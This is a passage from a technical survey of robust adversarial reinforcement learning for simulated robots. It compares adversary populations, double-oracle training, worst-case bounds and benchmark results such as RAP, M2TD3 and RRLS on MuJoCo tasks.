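the agent maximises and the adversary minimises. The pair (0, 0) is an equilibrium, but both gradients also vanish wherever θω = ½, and those points are not equilibria. In the limit of small steps, ordinary gradients and the extragradient method get stuck on this curve if they start with θω above ½. A Newton method with exact second derivatives never changes θω at all. From a point on the curve, two Langevin steps lower the expected value of θω. At θ = ω = 0.707, η = 0.1 and full noise, the decrease is about 0.01. This proves that noise can dislodge the players from a false stopping point, but not that they reach the equilibrium. The equilibrium also requires no mixing, so the example doesn't test whether the method finds a mixed strategy.

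In their main experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues added the method to DDPG and used Tessler and colleagues' noisy action game with α = 0.1. They trained on eight MuJoCo tasks with five seeds and 500,000 steps each, then removed the adversary and changed the mass or friction. They report more robust results than with ordinary or extragradient training, including on InvertedPendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had done badly. A version built on TD3 also beat SAC on every task except Walker.

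The comparison favours MixedNE-LD in one respect, because the search for its exploration settings covered 24 combinations per task, compared with 6 for each baseline. The training schedule makes it doubtful that the method sampled from a mixed equilibrium, because K stays at 1 for about the first 69,000 updates, and by then the noise has fallen to 3% of its initial size.

Another of their experiments removed the adversary and kept K = 1. The resulting algorithm, DDPG with noise in the policy's weight updates, still did as well as or better than the baselines trained against an adversary. Noise can therefore explain at least part of the improvement without any mixed equilibrium.

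### Populations and adversary overfitting

Vinitsky and colleagues represent the adversary's mixed strategy with several networks. Their method, RAP, starts n adversaries from random weights and picks one uniformly for each episode. After a batch of episodes, it updates the agent on the whole batch and each adversary only on the episodes it played. The adversaries' diversity comes from their random starting weights and noisy gradients, because the objective has no term that rewards them for differing.

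On paper, the population leaves the robust problem unchanged. For a fixed agent, each adversary can choose the same worst case, so

max_θ min_{φ₁,…,φₙ} (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, φᵢ) = max_θ min_φ J(θ, φ),

where J is the return and φᵢ are the weights of adversary i. The difference appears when the agent learns a best reply to adversaries that are already there. In the wind game, suppose n adversaries take the positions that hurt a best-replying robot most, which splits them as evenly as possible between north and south:

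| Adversaries | North / south | Robot's lean | Return in training | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 / 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3 / 2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 6 / 5 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The first row is an extreme case of adversary overfitting. The robot has learned the best reply to one opponent and earns a perfect return in training, but another permitted opponent reduces its return to zero.

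To check trained networks for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents trained against one adversary earned a high return against their own but did very badly against those from other seeds. Agents trained against three adversaries generally maintained their performance after the swap. The researchers ran 20 trials per pairing. But for the groups of three, they averaged the score over all three opponents, which can hide a bad result against one of them. They also acknowledge that the adversaries in these groups might have been weaker, so they tested the agents on changed dynamics as well.

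The adversaries in these experiments could add at most 0.25 to each motor command, while the agent's commands could range from −1 to 1. All methods used PPO and the same total number of simulator steps. Vinitsky and colleagues chose the training settings on a validation grid that scaled the torso's mass and the friction of the whole robot, then trained with ten seeds. The eight held-out tests for each robot gave high friction to some parts of the robot or the floor and low friction to the rest. Each cell below gives the average return over the eight tests, then the return on the worst of them.

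| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 472 / 410 | 5592 / 4400 | 2908 / 130 |
| one adversary | 913 / 490 | 5664 / 5110 | 3206 / 420 |
| three adversaries | 1598 / 600 | 6046 / 4960 | 3272 / 210 |
| five adversaries | 1565 / 580 | 6406 / 5560 | 3203 / 160 |
| domain randomisation | 1636 / 1560 | 3656 / 2800 | 3613 / 700 |

Training against three adversaries gave a higher average return than training against one on every robot, by 75% on Hopper, 7% on HalfCheetah and 2% on Ant. On Hopper, three adversaries and domain randomisation have nearly the same average, but domain randomisation has a return of 1,560 on its worst test, compared with 600 for the population. The population's returns were above 2,000 on five of the Hopper tests but barely improved on the other three. On Ant's worst test, one adversary did better than three or five, although the spread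 between runs was large. The evidence that populations improve generalisation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the worst case.

On the Hopper validation grid, policies trained against a single adversary scored 1094, slightly worse than the 1182 scored by policies trained without one, while those trained against three adversaries scored 2039. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL's single adversary had worked better because its designers chose where it pushed.

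Domain randomisation had the advantage of training on the same ranges used for validation. It still failed on HalfCheetah, where it learned to do well at low friction but lost much more elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, it became the most robust method. Its poor result with the original range, under the same conditions it trained on, suggests an optimisation problem as well as the weakness of maximising an average.

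They leave open whether populations help by approximating a mixed strategy or by raising the chance that at least one adversary is strong. They suggest testing this with a single adversary that receives a source of randomness as an extra input. If that input were a random number fixed for each episode, one network could push north for some values and south for others.

RAP's agents also had no memory, so they could not identify which adversary they were facing. Adding memory would bring training closer to the per-episode game, but it would still differ from the fixed-mass problem because each adversary can vary its push from state to state. To match the fixed-mass problem, each member of the population has to be a plausible kernel, such as a simulator with one fixed mass.

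### Growing a population with double oracle

RAP gives every adversary the same weight, which is why three adversaries did worse than two in the wind game. The double-oracle method calculates the weights:

1. Start with one agent policy and one adversary policy.
2. Measure the return for every pair of policies found so far, and solve this table as a zero-sum game. The solution is a mixed strategy for each player.
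3. Find the agent's best reply to the adversary's mixture, and the adversary's best reply to the agent's.
4. Add any new policies to the table and repeat until neither reply improves on the mixtures.

The best replies also bound the value of the full game. The agent's mixture guarantees what it earns against the adversary's best reply, and no agent can guarantee more than the best reply to the adversary's mixture earns. In the wind game, starting with a robot that leans north into a north wind, the method gives:

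| Round | Robot's policies | Winds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | north | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | north | north, south | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | north, south | north, south | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | north, south, upright | north, south | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the replies are exact and there are finitely many policies, the method always ends at an equilibrium, though in the worst case only after adding every policy. Policy-space response oracles extend the method to large games by training each reply with reinforcement learning. GRAD, Liang and colleagues' method for coupled disturbances, uses this approach.

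Bounds computed from trained replies are unreliable. A weak adversary makes the lower bound too high, and a weak agent makes the upper bound too low. Both errors make the gap between them look smaller than it is, so training may stop too early.

The final agent may also be a mixture, in which case its guarantee is an average over draws. In round 3 the robot leans north or south with equal probability and guarantees ½ on average. If a designer draws one of these two policies and installs it permanently, the robot earns 0 whenever the wind is wrong for that policy.

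### Population size and redundant adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues tried populations of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. The average held-out return rose as the population grew to three, then generally declined. They suspect that each adversary in the larger populations received too little data because the total number of simulator steps was fixed, but they did not test this. Three and five adversaries both worked reasonably well on all three robots, so either is a sensible starting point.

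Theory is little help in choosing the number of adversaries. If the return is concave in the agent's d parameters, some worst-case mixture uses at most d + 1 adversaries. The wind game has one parameter and needs two adversaries. For a neural network, the return isn't concave in the parameters, so this bound doesn't apply, and d + 1 would be in the thousands anyway.

A designer can instead train separate agents against one, two, three, five and more adversaries, using the same total number of steps for each agent, then freeze the agents and test them against new adversaries from other seeds. The population is large enough when adding members no longer raises the lowest return in these tests by more than the variation between runs. The return against the training population is a poor guide to the right size because it can fall while the worst case improves, as in the wind game.

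Redundant adversaries waste data and, under uniform sampling, distort the agent's policy. Two copies of the north wind and one south wind make the robot lean north. Comparing network weights doesn't reliably reveal such copies, because different weights can produce the same pushes. A better test compares the returns that different agents earn against each adversary:

| Wind | Robot leans north | Robot upright | Robot leans south |
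|---|---|---|---|
| north, full strength | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| north, 90% strength | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.098 |
| south, full strength | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The weaker north wind is redundant because a mixture of 99% full north wind and 1% south wind does more harm to each of the three robots, leaving them with returns of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.01. A linear program can search for such a mixture in a larger table. If the returns are noisy, the difference between them must exceed the measurement error before the designer removes an adversary.

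When an adversary has zero weight in the current solution, it is safer to stop updating it and keep its saved policy in the table than to delete it. In round 2 of the double-oracle example, the adversary puts all its weight on the south wind, because the only robot leans north. Once the robot learns to lean south, the north wind matters again. Deleting the north wind would send training back into the cycle that the population was meant to prevent.

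## Measuring the worst case when the adversary is imperfect

A trained adversary shows only the worst dynamics it managed to find. Write W(π) for the true worst-case return of a policy π, and Ŵ(π) for its return under the kernel the adversary found. If that kernel belongs to the uncertainty set, Ŵ(π) cannot be lower than W(π), because W(π) is the minimum over the whole set. The inner error,

e(π) = Ŵ(π) − W(π),

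is therefore never negative, and the reported robustness is too high by exactly this amount.

### From inner error to lost return

Suppose the inner error is at most δ for every policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest reported worst case and π* the robust optimum. Then

W(π̂) ≥ Ŵ(π̂) − δ ≥ Ŵ(π*) − δ ≥ W(π*) − δ.

The first step uses the limit on the error, the second holds because π̂ has the highest report, and the third holds because reports are never too low. The selected policy is therefore within δ of the robust optimum. If training stops η short of the highest report, the loss is at most δ + η.

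Keeping the two errors separate gives a sharper result:

W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*).

If an adversary overstates every policy's worst-case return by 20, training still picks the same policy, although the reported return is 20 too high. Uneven errors can change the choice. Suppose a slow gait has a true worst-case return of 70 and a fast gait has one of 40. The adversary nearly finds the slow gait's weakness, giving an estimate of 72, but misses the fast gait's, giving an estimate of 85. Training then picks the fast gait, whose true worst-case return is 30 lower.

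Training tends to produce such cases. The gradient of Ŵ is the gradient of W plus the gradient of e, so gradient ascent can raise Ŵ by making the policy more robust or by making its weakness harder to find. Comparing many policies has a similar effect. If 20 policies all have a true worst case of 50, and the adversary independently overstates each by 5 with probability 0.9 and by 30 with probability 0.1, there is an 88% chance that the highest estimate is 80.

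*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives an example in which attacks falsify what the agent observes. On HalfCheetah, one attack used the agent's own value function to choose the false observations. Under this attack, plain SAC had a return of 3424, while a version of SAC trained to act consistently under small observation errors had 2601. Under the strongest of all the attacks tested, plain SAC's return was −51 and the other version's was 2026, so a designer who had only the value-function attack would have chosen the less robust policy.

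### When the inner problem is a decision process

For a finite model with a compact s-rectangular set, a designer can make the inner error as small as desired. With the policy fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process, which Grand-Clément solves by value iteration. Let 𝒫_s be the set of next-state probabilities allowed at state s. Value iteration then repeats the update

v(s) ← min over P(s) in 𝒫_s of Σ_a π(s, a) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

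Each update multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ, so reducing it a hundredfold takes at most 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. If v is within ε of the true worst-case values, the kernel that attains the minima has an inner error of at most 2γε/(1 − γ). This bound is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99, so the kernel's error may be much larger than the error in v.

The same update also gives a lower bound. Grand-Clément writes the worst-case values as the solution of a convex program, whose constraint is that the update must not lower v at any state. Every v that meets this constraint lies at or below the true worst-case values, because further updates can only raise it on the way there. Adding a constant to any v, even a poor guess, makes it meet the constraint. If one update changes every entry of v by at least a and at most b, the worst-case value v_π satisfies

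v(s) + a/(1 − γ) ≤ v_π(s) ≤ v(s) + b/(1 − γ).

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall. The adversary sets the probability of falling between 0.1 and 0.3 and the probability of getting up again between 0.4 and 0.8. At γ = 0.9, starting from v = 0, the bounds on the upright robot's worst-case return are:

| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
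| 2 | 4.60 | 7.30 |
| 3 | 5.84 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 6.18 | 6.37 |

The true value is 6.30. After four updates v is only 2.55, so the bounds are far more informative than the values they come from. An adversary that learned to make the robot fall with probability 0.3, but stopped at 0.6 for the probability of getting up, would give an estimate of 7.03. Since the lower bound is 6.18, we can tell that this estimate is less than 0.9 too high without finding the better attack.

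Each update requires a minimisation at every state, which is a linear program for sets that limit the L1 distance from the nominal probabilities. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) notes that the worst-case time of general solvers grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states. The paper's own methods take time nearly proportional to the number of states. For continuous states, Li and colleagues estimate the adversary's action values from samples of the given kernels, which adds sampling and approximation errors.

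### A tolerance that shrinks during training

Solving the inner problem precisely for every intermediate policy is wasteful, but solving it loosely can prevent convergence. Ho and colleagues recall several natural versions of robust policy iteration that cycle forever on some inputs. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, avoid both problems by starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it:

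1. Find a kernel whose return is within ε_t of the current policy's worst case.
2. Take a gradient step that improves the policy against this kernel, and project the result back onto valid action probabilities.
3. Multiply the tolerance by γ or less, and repeat.
4. At the end, return the policy with the best recorded worst case.

For s-rectangular uncertainty sets, Wang and colleagues state a guarantee that the policy comes within ε of the best stationary policy after on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates, provided that every state can be the starting state. They also state this for any compact set, but that broader claim is false. Kitamura and colleagues give a counterexample in which the policy gets stuck even when the inner problem is solved exactly.

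For convex rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues also solve the inner problem by gradient steps on the kernel. With S states and A actions, their bound on the number of steps is

32γS³AD²/((1 − γ)⁶ε_t²),

where D, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the policy and kernel can concentrate visits relative to the starting distribution. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps even at D = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, value iteration finds an equally accurate kernel in fewer than 100 updates. The gradient bound is a worst-case guarantee and real runs may be much shorter, but it gives no reason to prefer gradients when value iteration is feasible.

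The tolerance rule soon becomes impossible to follow exactly. At γ = 0.9, a tolerance that starts at 1 falls below 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, after 350 rounds. Step 4 also compares reports made at different tolerances, so an early policy may be chosen only because the adversary was allowed a larger error when that policy was evaluated. A designer can avoid this by saving the policies and recomputing every worst case at the final precision before choosing.

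Wang and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated decision processes of three sizes, with 50 instances of each. They computed the true optimum separately by robust value iteration, and the method's error fell to zero, which is good evidence that it converges on such problems. On a stock-ordering problem, they used an adversary with fewer parameters, which can only tilt the nominal probabilities according to chosen features of the next state. The resulting policy performed much better in the worst case than one from ordinary policy gradient, but the restricted adversary may still miss kernels that its features cannot express. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) keeps the shrinking tolerances and extends the approach to softmax policies, the usual form for neural networks with discrete actions.

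### Several candidates for the worst parameters

For a simulated robot with a neural-network policy, no practical method can guarantee that the inner error stays within a given tolerance. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) try to reduce this error by searching for the worst case from several starting points at once. Their method, M2TD3, covers simulator parameters, such as mass, that stay fixed within each episode but may differ between episodes.

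M2TD3 builds on TD3. Its critic, the network that estimates returns, takes the parameters as an extra input, so the algorithm can follow the critic's gradient towards values that lower the estimated return. A single search can stop at a local minimum. It might settle on a mass of 8 kg, where the fast gait earns 85, and never reach 12 kg, where it earns 40. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates, trains the policy against whichever has the lowest estimated return, and moves only that one along the gradient. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst.

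The critic must also be accurate away from the current candidates, or the search will miss harmful parameters there. Early training episodes therefore use parameters drawn uniformly from the whole range, and later episodes use parameters mostly near the candidates.

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters, training ten policies per method and task. They tested each policy on all combinations of ten values per parameter, up to 1,000 in total. They ran 30 episodes at each combination and reported the lowest average. The table shows this figure, followed by the average over all combinations.

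| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, two parameters | 4130 / 5440 | 1640 / 6320 |
| InvertedPendulum, one parameter | 822 / 966 | 318 / 932 |
| Walker, one parameter | 2830 / 3700 | 2190 / 3590 |
| HalfCheetah, three parameters | 930 / 3790 | 1090 / 5540 |

M2TD3 had better worst-case performance than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation may have done better on the other six because optimising an average is more stable than optimising a minimum. They also adapted RARL so that its adversary chose simulator parameters instead of forces. When both methods used DDPG, their own method had better worst-case performance than this version of RARL on all 19 tasks.

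In an experiment on InvertedPendulum, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The gain from one to ten is about twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence on a single task. When rarely used candidates were not replaced, the worst-case return with five candidates fell to 541. Replacing candidates that were too close together made no clear difference.

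Measuring the worst case on a grid introduces two errors with opposite signs. The grid can miss a worse value between its points, which makes the reported return too high. But the lowest of many noisy averages is low partly by chance, which makes the reported return too low. If the true return were 100 everywhere and each average had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest average would be about 92 on a grid of 10 points and 84 on a grid of 1,000. Estimating the return again from new episodes at the lowest-scoring point removes the second error.

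### Estimates without a separate adversary

Training an adversary for every policy takes a lot of computation, so some methods estimate the worst case from what the agent has already learned. The two below cover only bounded errors in the agent's observations, so they cannot measure the effect of a wrong value for mass or friction.

The method in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, called VALT, relies on a symmetry. For a fixed policy, the adversary's best value is the agent's worst value with the sign reversed, so one value function serves both. Let V(s, s̃) be the agent's estimated return when the true state is s and it acts on the false observation s̃. One version of VALT gives each false observation a probability proportional to

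p(s̃) exp(−V(s, s̃)/α),

where p is uniform over the allowed observations and α sets how soft the adversary is. The other version mixes the worst observation found by gradient search with uniformly random ones.

Both versions make the worst case milder, as QARL's partly random adversary does, so even exact values would generally be higher than the true worst-case return. If two observations are equally likely under p and lead to returns of 100 and 60, the formula's penalised value at α = 10 is 66.7 instead of 60, ignoring the entropy bonus in the agent's objective.

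On HalfCheetah, VALT's two versions kept returns of 4647 and 3584 under the strongest attack, while SAC trained alternately with a separate adversary kept 1823 and used six times as many simulator steps. The strongest attack was the value-function attack for the first version of VALT and a separately trained adversary for the second. On Walker2d, the version of SAC with consistent actions kept 5180, more than either version of VALT. These returns are for the median training seed of each method.

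Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate the worst case from ordinary training episodes. Their method, Advis, has three steps:

1. Compute limits on the policy network's output over all allowed false observations, using a convex relaxation, which gives limits that are guaranteed but may be too wide.
2. Within these limits, lower the probability of each recorded action that did better than expected, and raise the probability of each that did worse.
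3. Reweight the recorded returns by the product, over all steps, of the new probability divided by the old one.

These products are unstable over long episodes. After 100 steps, the weight is 0.006 if every ratio is 0.95 and 131 if every ratio is 1.05. Andam and colleagues therefore use short windows of each episode, lower-variance estimators, and an attack size that grows during training.

Even without sampling noise, the result does not bound the true worst case. The wide limits in step 1 can make it too low, and step 2 can make it too high because an action that looks good under normal conditions may lead to bad outcomes when later observations are also false.

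| Method | Perturbations covered | Its estimate compared with the true worst case |
|---|---|---|
| double-loop policy gradient | transition probabilities in a finite model | too high by at most the tolerance, if the inner solver meets it |
| M2TD3 | listed simulator parameters, fixed within each episode | too high or too low, because the critic can err either way |
| VALT | bounded observation errors | softened, and also subject to critic errors |
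| Advis | bounded observation errors | too high or too low |

Andam and colleagues trained 432 attackers with different settings against each of six defences and compared the strongest 5% for each. These groups overlapped little, so an attacker tuned on one policy may be weak against another. The uneven errors in the gait example can arise this way in practice. Their full test used 2,328 attackers per agent and about 8,300 CPU-hours per task for the six methods. Random searches of up to 56 settings never beat the strongest attacker in a full grid of 432.

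Under the strongest attack, Advis scored 4111 on HalfCheetah, 1569 on Hopper and 2155 on Walker2d, compared with 4028, 1129 and 1624 for the best alternatives. The lead on HalfCheetah is small relative to the spread between runs. Andam and colleagues also used the full set of attackers to choose each method's settings, so the reported figures may still be too high if all of these attackers missed some weaknesses.

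### Bracketing a policy's worst case

Since no single estimate is reliable, a designer can trap the worst case between an upper bound U from searching and a lower bound L from calculation:

1. Freeze the policy and train adversaries against it from several random starts and with several settings. Include adversaries trained against other policies, as in the swaps of Vinitsky and colleagues.
2. Take the most harmful adversary and run it on new episodes. The average return, plus a margin for noise, is U. With 100 episodes and a standard deviation of 20, a margin of 3.3 gives about 95% confidence.
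3. Double the adversaries' training time and repeat until U stops falling.
4. Compute L by a method that covers the whole uncertainty set.
5. Report both numbers. The inner error of the reported worst case is at most U − L.

Restarts help only if each has some chance of finding the worst case. If that chance is 20%, ten restarts all miss it 11% of the time, and twenty all miss it 1% of the time. If the worst attack needs memory and the adversary network has none, no number of restarts will find it. A grid search or a different type of attack is then more useful than another seed.

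For a finite model with an s-rectangular set, the Bellman lower bound above is enough. If the set links different states, the same calculation on its rectangular hull still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be loose. In the two-state system with a shared q, for example, the bound is 0 while the true value is 4.99.

A grid can do better there if we can bound how fast the return changes between grid points. Wang and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the return changes by at most √(SA)/(1 − γ)² times the distance between two kernels. For the two-state system at γ = 0.9, about 1,400 values of q are therefore enough to estimate the worst case to within 0.1. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters, so this method works only when there are few of them.

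For a linear controller, the Riccati equation with a suitable penalty on the disturbance gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost, and so a lower bound on the return. For false observations, a convex relaxation bounds the actions a network can take at each state, but a robust Bellman calculation must still turn those bounds into a bound on the return. For a walking robot in MuJoCo with an unknown mass, usually none of these methods gives a useful bound. The designer then has only U and can claim only that the search found nothing worse.

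The gap between the lower and upper bounds does not always have to close. Suppose the slow gait's worst-case return lies between 66 and 72 and the fast gait's between 35 and 85. The ranges overlap, so either gait could be better. If a longer search lowers the fast gait's upper bound to 41, the slow gait is better, even though neither worst case is known exactly. Only the slow gait would then meet a required return of at least 60.

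The loss from choosing the wrong policy is at most the inner error of the policy chosen, so the designer should first use computing time to attack the policy with the highest report. If its report falls below the runner-up's, the designer should attack the runner-up next. The search can stop when the leader's report holds up against much stronger adversaries, although only a lower bound can prove that it will keep holding up.

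When the gap between L and U stays wide, the designer can check which bound still moves. If U keeps falling as the adversary trains longer, the adversary was too weak. If L rises when the calculation uses finer limits, the relaxation was too loose. If neither moves, the worst case could be anywhere between them, and the designer can't tell whether the policy meets a required return that lies in that range.

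## Testing policies on perturbations they were not trained on

Worst-case bounds apply only to the uncertainty set the designer specified. A real robot may have a slow motor or a biased sensor that the set omits, and the training adversary may have missed perturbations within the set that the policy handles badly. Testers therefore need both new attacks within the set and perturbations from outside it.

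### A test protocol

1. Freeze the policy, including any running averages that rescale its inputs.
2. Train fresh adversaries from several seeds, with the same powers and strength as the training adversary. Do this for the baselines too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* gives no adversarial result for SAC because SAC has no adversary of its own, but a tester can train one against any frozen policy.
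3. Sweep the physical parameters, first one at a time and then together. If the braking cart starts to brake 0.8 m from the wall, it stops in time with a mass of 1.5 kg (0.75 m) or with a motor at 70% strength (0.71 m). With both faults it needs 1.07 m and hits the wall.
4. Add types of perturbation that were absent from training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends testing on held-out parameter settings, sensor conditions and delays, as well as on the nominal robot.
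5. Compare the policy with ordinary training and with domain randomisation at equal computing cost. Count the adversary's updates and the runs spent on tuning.
6. Find the lowest return of each seed in each test, then report the median and the minimum over seeds. Averaging over seeds first can hide failures. If one robot earns 100 when heavy and 0 when light, and another does the reverse, the average is 50 at both masses, although each robot has a mass at which it earns nothing.

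Domain randomisation is a serious competitor in step 5. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, with a suitable sampling distribution, domain randomisation approaches the optimum at the best possible rate as data grows. The paper gives a worse bound for robust control and conjectures that the method's conservatism makes this gap unavoidable.

### Three causes of a failed test

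A policy may fail because the perturbation lay outside the trained set, because the training adversary was weak, or because training had not converged. Further experiments can help to tell these causes apart:

| Experiment | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| continue training unchanged | the failed test improves | training had not converged |
| train against fresh adversaries with the old powers, then test with another new set | returns improve, although unchanged training did not help | weak adversary |
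| add the failing perturbation to training | the failed test improves, although neither experiment above helped | perturbation outside the trained set |
| train a policy on the failing perturbation alone | it fails too | the task may be impossible under this perturbation |

The first two causes overlap in alternating training, where the adversary may be weak because it, too, has not converged. *UACER* tests the agent every five alternating iterations and records how far its performance drops between consecutive iterations. Large drops late in training are a warning sign, but a steady curve does not prove that training has reached an equilibrium.

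When the mass or friction changes, the designer can also calculate whether any permitted disturbance reproduces the new dynamics, as in the coverage check for the cart.

### Changed masses and friction

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, covers 17 robust methods and 273 perturbation configurations. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups did much worse as the perturbations grew. The kind of perturbation a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so coverage of the tested perturbations cannot by itself explain the results.

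In *RRLS*, an earlier benchmark, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested RARL and four other methods on simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters, such as floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass. They built every method on TD3, trained it for five million steps with ten seeds, and tested the policies on a uniform grid of parameter values, keeping the parameters fixed during each episode. Each cell below gives the worst return on the grid, then the average.

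| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no adversary | −124 / 2600 | −546 / 2351 | 69 / 733 | 114 / 2965 |
| domain randomisation | 20 / 7501 | 2211 / 6170 | 245 / 1688 | 1318 / 4611 |
| M2TD3 | 2323 / 5577 | 2032 / 4001 | 274 / 1193 | 2214 / 4311 |
| RARL | 960 / 4651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 360 / 2493 |
| noisy action adversary | −745 / 4198 | −819 / 1389 | 6 / 340 | 16 / 1501 |

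RARL had a higher worst-case return than TD3 on all four robots, but a lower average return on three. Domain randomisation had the highest average return on every robot, and a higher worst-case return than RARL on all but Ant. M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return except on HalfCheetah, where its difference from domain randomisation was not statistically significant. On a fifth task, in which a humanoid stands up, results varied too much between runs to rank the methods. Results also varied widely on other tasks. For example, M2TD3's worst-case return on Walker was 2214 ± 1330.

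M2TD3 and domain randomisation had an advantage because they trained on the parameter ranges used in the test. Tessler and colleagues' noisy action adversary changes only motor commands. Policies trained with it earned 10,990 on HalfCheetah, 3140 on Hopper and 5170 on Walker against their own adversaries. They had clearly learned to do well in their own game, so unfinished training is an unlikely explanation for their collapse on the grid. The changed masses and friction were probably outside the set of perturbations they trained on, but a weak adversary may also have contributed. Testing the policies against new action adversaries would show whether it did.

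RARL's results are harder to explain because the published comparison cannot separate two possible causes. RARL may have converged poorly, since on HalfCheetah it earned only −74 against its own adversary, with a spread of 669, and on Walker its training curve levelled off only near the end of the five million steps. If its adversary applied forces, as Zouitine and colleagues describe, many of the changed dynamics may also have been outside RARL's uncertainty set.

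Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but the test varies it from 0.1 to 3.0. The grid therefore excludes the nominal robot, and the average return in the table is weak evidence of performance without model error.

Including the test conditions in training does not guarantee good performance under them. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained policies on several ranges of dynamics. The broader ranges overlapped with the test conditions, yet they did not consistently produce better policies than the narrower ones. The paper suggests that a broad range makes learning harder and leaves less experience of each part of the range. Longer training on the broad ranges would help test this explanation.

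*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that its policy, trained on recorded data, lost 42.1% of its performance under the mildest change in body shape, while two baselines lost 62.4% and 78.9%. The paper attributes its policy's loss to the source data, which contained no changes in shape. But such changes may also be harder to handle than the other perturbations tested, so checking this explanation requires repeating the experiment with shape changes in the training data.

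### Injected disturbances

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP on a cart that balances a pole. After training, they injected disturbances of five shapes: white noise, a step, an impulse, a sawtooth wave and a triangle wave. They applied each disturbance to the observations, the actions, or the dynamics (as a force at the top of the pole).

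Overall, RARL and RAP did about as well as PPO. RAP did best with white noise on the actions, and RARL was slightly ahead under a step force on the pole. But PPO kept almost its full return under steps of up to 5 N on its actions, and RARL and RAP failed more often than PPO and SAC under a sawtooth wave. Without tests against newly trained adversaries, we can't tell whether RARL and RAP had trained against weak adversaries or faced forces outside the sets they trained on.

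Glossop and colleagues checked for unfinished training in a related experiment. They trained PPO with white noise in the dynamics, expecting it to cope better with the same noise in the test. It usually did worse than PPO trained without noise, apart from small gains at high noise levels. Extending training from one million steps to two million did not help, so too little training is an unlikely cause. Missing coverage is also unlikely, because the training and test noise were the same. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agent failed to learn the behaviour of the cart and the noise together. The check covered only PPO, so it does not rule out poor convergence in RARL.

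The score divides the return by the episode length, so a pole that stays almost upright for 50 steps and then falls can score nearly as well as one that stays up for all 250. Reporting the number of falls separately would avoid this problem.

### Robust training on sensor inputs

Adversarial training can also make a robot perform worse when nobody attacks it. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied a real wheeled robot that follows a person. They trained its networks on labelled examples rather than in a disturbance game. One network used laser scans to steer the robot, with the rule that it must not drive forward when an object is less than 20 cm ahead. Higher safety levels applied this rule to more possible scans.

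| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Real scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network passed every scenario, but a crafted scan could make it drive towards an object 10 cm away. The other networks had a proven guarantee against such attacks. The failures in the table happened without attacks, so they measure lost nominal performance. The level 3 network failed in training, since it did not fit even its training data. The networks at levels 1 and 2 fitted their training data but did worse on new examples, so more training would probably not have been enough.

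A second network classified hand gestures from camera images. It made two harmful mistakes after ordinary training, two after training against changes of one brightness step per pixel, and 18 after training against changes of two steps. After the two-step training, its accuracy on attacked training images was 32.5%, about the same as random guessing among the three gestures.

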